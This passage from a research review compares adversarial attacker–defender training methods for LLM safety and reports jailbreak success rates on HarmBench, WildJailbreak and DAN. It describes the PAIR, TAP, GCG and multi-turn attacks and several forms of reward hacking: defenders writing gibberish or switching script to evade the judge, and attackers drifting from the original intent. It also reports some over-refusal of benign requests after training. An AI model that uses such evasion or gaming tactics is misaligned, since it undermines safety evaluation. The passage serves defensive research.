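Here w is the preferred text, l is the rejected one, π is the probability the current model gives to a text, π_ref is the probability the original model gave it, and σ is the logistic function. The loss falls as w becomes more likely relative to l. The constant β, set to 0.1, controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its original behaviour.

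Paulus and colleagues also derive an equilibrium, at which the probability of each answer y is proportional to π_ref(y)e^(R(y)/β), where R is the reward implied by the judge's preferences. Under this formula, a harmful answer's probability can become tiny but never zero. If the judge prefers a safe answer to a harmful one 73% of the time, their rewards differ by 1, and with β = 0.1 the odds of the harmful answer relative to the safe one fall by a factor of about 22,000.

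They say that this equilibrium is unique because the best answer to each prompt doesn't depend on the attacker. That would be true if the defender knew the original request, but it sees only the rewritten one. When the same rewritten request could come from a harmful or a benign original, the best answer depends on how often the attacker uses it for each.

### One harmful and one benign request

Liu and colleagues give a pair of seeds that clearly illustrates the difference between the two reward schemes. The harmful seed is a request for a program that deletes government files, and the benign seed is a request for one that reads public government files.

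Self-RedTeam gives the defender one reward for a harmless answer and another for refusing harmful prompts and not refusing harmless ones. The attacker gets the same two rewards with their signs reversed. The table sets each reward to 1 and ignores the bonuses for format and meaning. It also assumes that the judge classifies the prompt correctly and does not count gibberish or related information as a refusal. For AdvGame, the table shows how well each answer meets the player's criterion.

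| Seed | Defender's answer | Self-RedTeam defender | Self-RedTeam attacker | AdvGame defender | AdvGame attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Writes the program | −2 | +2 | poor | good |
| Harmful | Refuses flatly | +2 | −2 | middling | poor |
| Harmful | Gives safe, related information | 0 | 0 | good | poor |
| Harmful | Gibberish | 0 | 0 | poor | poor |
| Benign | Writes the program | +2 | −2 | good | poor |
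| Benign | Refuses flatly | 0 | 0 | poor | middling |
| Benign | Gives only related information | +2 | −2 | poor | good |
| Benign | Gibberish | +2 | −2 | poor | poor |

Under AdvGame, gibberish is a bad outcome for both players on both requests. Their interests are still nearly opposite when answers are readable, so the game is non-zero-sum mainly because both players prefer readable, relevant answers.

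The objection only partly applies to Self-RedTeam. On the harmful request, gibberish earns the attacker 0, compared with −2 for a refusal and +2 for real success. On the benign request, gibberish counts as a complete win for the defender. The objection applies much better to a zero-sum version of AdvGame, because AdvGame's judge gives unreadable text its lowest scores, and reversing them would make gibberish one of the attacker's best results.

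### Where AdvGame's gains come from

Paulus and colleagues tested AdvGame on Qwen2.5-7B, Alibaba's seven-billion-parameter model. Their main safety test was a version of HarmBench that wraps harmful requests in ready-made attacks. They also used WildJailbreak, which contains disguised harmful requests, and DAN, which contains role-play prompts that tell a model to ignore its rules. The table gives the percentage of prompts that produced a harmful response.

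| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.6 | 69.6 | 36.3 |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8 | 41.1 | 36.3 |
| AdvGame trained with GRPO | 14.9 | 22.3 | 31.7 |
| AdvGame | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 |
| AdvGame, attacker not trained to attack | 5.1 | 16.6 | 15.0 |
| AdvGame, judge scores answers separately | 14.1 | 30.8 | 20.7 |
| AdvGame, no averaging of models | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 |

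The variant in the third row is the closest to Self-RedTeam. It uses GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which scores several answers to the same prompt and rewards each according to how far it is above or below the group's average. The two players have separate models and swapped rewards, but the variant lacks the comparisons and the DPO training. On HarmBench, it accounts for only 1.9 of the 12.1 points that AdvGame gains over Self-RedTeam, so most of the gain comes from other changes.

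Results differ on WildJailbreak, where the variant accounts for 18.8 of 32.6 points. On WildGuardTest, another set of disguised harmful requests, it accounts for 14.0 of 20.8. The swapped rewards may have contributed to this, but so may the separate models. Paulus and colleagues think separate models are important because a model that can write harmful attacks when asked is unsafe as a defender.

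The last two rows show how much the results depend on other parts of the method. When the judge scored answers one at a time, the harmful-response rate on HarmBench tripled to 14.1%. AdvGame generates its training text with a moving average of recent versions of each model, which makes training steadier. Without that average, the rate rose to 19.9%, worse than Self-RedTeam's, even though the attacker still had swapped rewards.

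The gibberish argument is plausible but untested, because none of these experiments changes only the attacker's reward. Testing it would require running AdvGame with the defender's preferences reversed for the attacker and everything else unchanged.

In the fifth row, the attacker learned to produce the right format but not to improve its attacks, and the defender still reached 5.1% on HarmBench. This is surprising for a method built around a game. Training the attacker made a clearer difference on WildJailbreak and DAN.

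Other experiments also give mixed results on whether the attacker has to learn. In Liu and colleagues' tests on Qwen2.5-7B, a defender trained on fixed attacks scored 15.9% on HarmBench, where lower is better, and Self-RedTeam scored 16.1%. Both runs mixed in ordinary conversation to keep the model useful. Without it, Self-RedTeam did better than training on fixed attacks, at 7.6% against 13.2%, but both models became much worse at following instructions. In *MAGIC*, a defender trained against a frozen attacker gave fewer harmful responses on WildJailbreak than one trained with the full method, 12.7% against 19.8%. However, it also complied with fewer of the requests in XSTest, which are safe but sound dangerous, at 81.2% against 94.5%.

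### Refusing too much and unreadable attacks

After AdvGame's training, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B complied with fewer of WildJailbreak's benign requests, which resemble attacks but are harmless. Its compliance fell from 98.8% to 69.9%, while Qwen's fell only from 100% to 94.4%. Paulus and colleagues attribute Llama's larger drop to its attacker, which they think was too weak to write the full range of suspicious-looking benign requests, so the defender got little training in answering them.

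Self-RedTeam fell to 72.8% on the same test, but this result came from a Llama model that Paulus and colleagues trained with the published code. Liu and colleagues' own Llama model complied with 93.6%, so the lower figure may partly reflect differences in training or judging. The GRPO variant of AdvGame had the lowest harmful-response rate on Llama, 1.7% on HarmBench, but it answered only 45.6% of the benign requests.

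Paulus and colleagues also ran attacks directly against the trained models. PAIR and TAP use a language model to refine a readable prompt by trial and error, while GCG uses gradients to find a string of characters, often meaningless, that makes the model comply. The figures for Qwen are percentages of successful attacks:

| Defender | PAIR | TAP | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45.0 | 48.8 | 61.6 |
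| Self-RedTeam | 37.2 | 40.3 | 23.4 |
| AdvGame | 7.2 | 10.0 | 25.3 |

AdvGame defends far better than Self-RedTeam against readable attacks but slightly worse against GCG. AdvGame's attacker stays close to its original model, so it writes ordinary language and the defender rarely sees anything like a GCG string. Paulus and colleagues do not aim to defend against such strings and suggest catching them with filters for improbable text. A real attacker wants a harmful answer regardless of which algorithm finds the prompt, so a system with this defender would depend on the filter.

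### Opposed rewards can also work

MAGIC provides evidence that the attacker's reward can stay close to the exact opposite of the defender's. It uses separate models for the attacker and defender, and the attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's, plus a bonus for correct format. Wen and colleagues first train the attacker on worked examples of 20 rewriting strategies, because an ordinary chatbot often refuses to write attacks. They then update the attacker and defender in turn with GRPO.

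In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) also used GRPO and separate attacker and defender models. A judge gives each answer to a harmful request an attack score A between 0 and 1. The attacker gets A and the defender gets 1 − A. The attacker earns a separate reward for the quality of its prompts, and the defender earns one for helping with benign requests.

This scheme avoids the gibberish problem even though its signs are opposed. The judge gives a high attack score only to an answer that is on topic and either harmful or detailed, so gibberish gets the attacker almost no reward. The problem arises when the designer reverses a measure of the defender's quality, which rewards the attacker for any bad answer. This scheme instead reverses a measure of the attacker's success, but the defender can then score well on harmful requests by writing nonsense. Bullwinkel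 and colleagues had to add a penalty for answering English requests in another script, because this was an easy way to evade the judge.

The next table compares the methods on Qwen2.5-7B. Each group used its own judges and tests, and the original model's rate of harmful responses ranges from 18.8% to 36.3%, so the share of harmful responses removed is a fairer comparison than the final rate. The last column shows how often the trained model complies with WildJailbreak's benign requests. All figures are percentages.

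| Method | Main rewards | HarmBench before | HarmBench after | Share removed | Benign compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | Opposed | 27.8 | 16.1 | 42 | 97.9 |
| AdvGame | Swapped | 31.6 | 4.7 | 85 | 94.4 |
| MAGIC | Opposed | 36.3 | 5.5 | 85 | 96.8 |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, 7B attacker | Opposed | 18.8 | 8.1 | 57 | 95.6 |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, 14B attacker | Opposed | 18.8 | 4.7 | 75 | 88.8 |

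MAGIC used opposed rewards and removed the same share as AdvGame. Wen and colleagues used the same model, Qwen3Guard, to give rewards and to judge this test, which may overstate MAGIC's performance. With GPT-4o as judge, MAGIC reduced the success rate of PAIR from 44.4% to 25.3%, a much smaller reduction than AdvGame's. It did better against GCG, reducing the success rate from 43.9% to 11.3%. Swapped rewards are not necessary for a low HarmBench score, although AdvGame has better results against attacks that, like PAIR, keep refining a readable prompt.

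Bullwinkel and colleagues repeated their training with three random seeds. Their full method averaged 4.9% on HarmBench with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, and one variant had a standard deviation of 5.0 points. If AdvGame's runs vary as much, its 1.9-point lead over Self-RedTeam with GRPO and the 0.4 points it gained by training the attacker could both be due to chance.

Their results also show that a defender can learn more from an attacker that starts strong. When the attacker began without prior training, the average on HarmBench rose to 7.1%. Refusing weak attacks is easier than finding new attacks, so the defender soon dominates and then learns little from the attacks.

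### Keeping the attacker to the original request

Image attackers cannot leave the perturbation ball, but a language model attacker can change a request's meaning completely. If it turns a harmful request into a harmless one, it may get a helpful answer and collect a reward without finding any weakness. *CHASE* (2026) calls this intent drift and warns against adding the reward for getting past a refusal to the reward for keeping the intent. If each reward is worth up to 1, a rewrite that drops the harmful content might earn 1 for getting an answer and 0.1 for keeping the intent, while a rewrite that keeps the intent fully but is refused earns only 1. The attacker would then learn to prefer the harmless rewrite.

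MAGIC's published rewards allow this. The reward for refusing depends on whether the original seed was harmful, and no term depends on whether the attacker keeps the seed's meaning. If the attacker makes a harmful seed harmless and the defender answers it, the defender gains a point for a safe answer and loses one for not refusing. The attacker gets 0, compared with −2 if it had kept the meaning and the defender had refused.

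A stricter approach is to make faithfulness a condition of any reward. *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution* (2026) uses

$$R_A = \mathbf{1}\left[\,\text{sim}(a, s) > \tau\,\right] \times R_{\text{judge}}$$

where sim measures how close the attack a is to the original intent s, and R_judge is 0 for a safe answer, 0.5 for a controversial one and 1 for an unsafe one. The first factor is 1 if the similarity exceeds the threshold τ and 0 otherwise, so a rewrite that has drifted too far earns nothing. AdvGame applies a similar rule by making unfaithful rewrites lose every comparison with faithful ones. Both rules do the job of the perturbation ball, but their limits depend on a model's judgement of meaning, which an attacker may learn to exploit.

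### Varied attacks and larger models

An attacker that stays on topic can still rely on one tactic. Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, and it used a single tactic in 86.3% of its attacks. In Self-RedTeam, where the defender also learned, no tactic accounted for more than 30% of attacks. Bullwinkel and colleagues' attacker narrowed to a few approaches even though the defender kept changing, and two methods for varying its word choices did not solve the problem.

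*DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tries to correct this through the attacker's reward. It keeps MAGIC's opposed rewards and adds a reward, for the attacker only, for using neglected kinds of attack. It sorts attacks into 120 combinations of 12 harm categories and 10 styles. The added reward measures how much an attack evens out the spread of attacks over these combinations, as a fraction of the most that any single attack could. The attacker receives the full amount if the attack succeeds and half if it fails.

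Yu and colleagues describe the result as a general-sum game, meaning that the rewards need not cancel. The attacker can earn reward for variety without reducing the defender's reward. This differs from zero-sum training in another way than AdvGame does, because the attacker is still rewarded when the defender fails and the extra term only broadens the search.

Yu and colleagues tested the MAGIC and DACE attackers on four models that neither had trained against. The MAGIC attacker's success rate fell from 43.9% after 150 training steps to 14.3% after 300, below the 33.5% of an untrained attacker, while the DACE attacker's rose from 63.5% to 67.7%. Late in training, the DACE attacker used 88% of the combinations and the MAGIC attacker used 46%, but both concentrated on a few. By a standard measure of evenness, this was equivalent to using about 32 combinations equally often for DACE and 29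 for MAGIC.

DACE also produced a safer defender than MAGIC did. On Qwen2.5-7B, the rate of harmful responses was 2.4% on HarmBench, compared with MAGIC's 5.5%, and 6.8% on WildJailbreak, compared with 19.8%. The attacker's new reward may not explain all of this improvement, because DACE also stores successful attacks and keeps retraining the defender on those that still seem dangerous.

The largest defenders in these experiments have 14 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues used Self-RedTeam to reduce Qwen2.5-14B's harmful responses on HarmBench from 13.1% to 6.4%. In the tests by Wen and colleagues and by Yu and colleagues, the original 14B model scored 17.1%, MAGIC 1.3% and DACE 1.9%, so DACE's advantage on this test disappeared. However, DACE's average lead over MAGIC against a set of automated attacks grew from 4.3 points on the 7B model to 6.9 on the 14B model. Paulus and colleagues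 trained only 7B and 8B defenders, so their results don't show whether swapped rewards would help a larger one.

All of these defenders trained mainly on single prompts, and attacks that spread a request over a conversation still work against them. X-Teaming plans ten such conversations for each harmful request and succeeds if any of them works. It succeeded on 94.9% of requests against the original Qwen2.5-7B, 85.4% against MAGIC's defender and 79.1% against DACE's.
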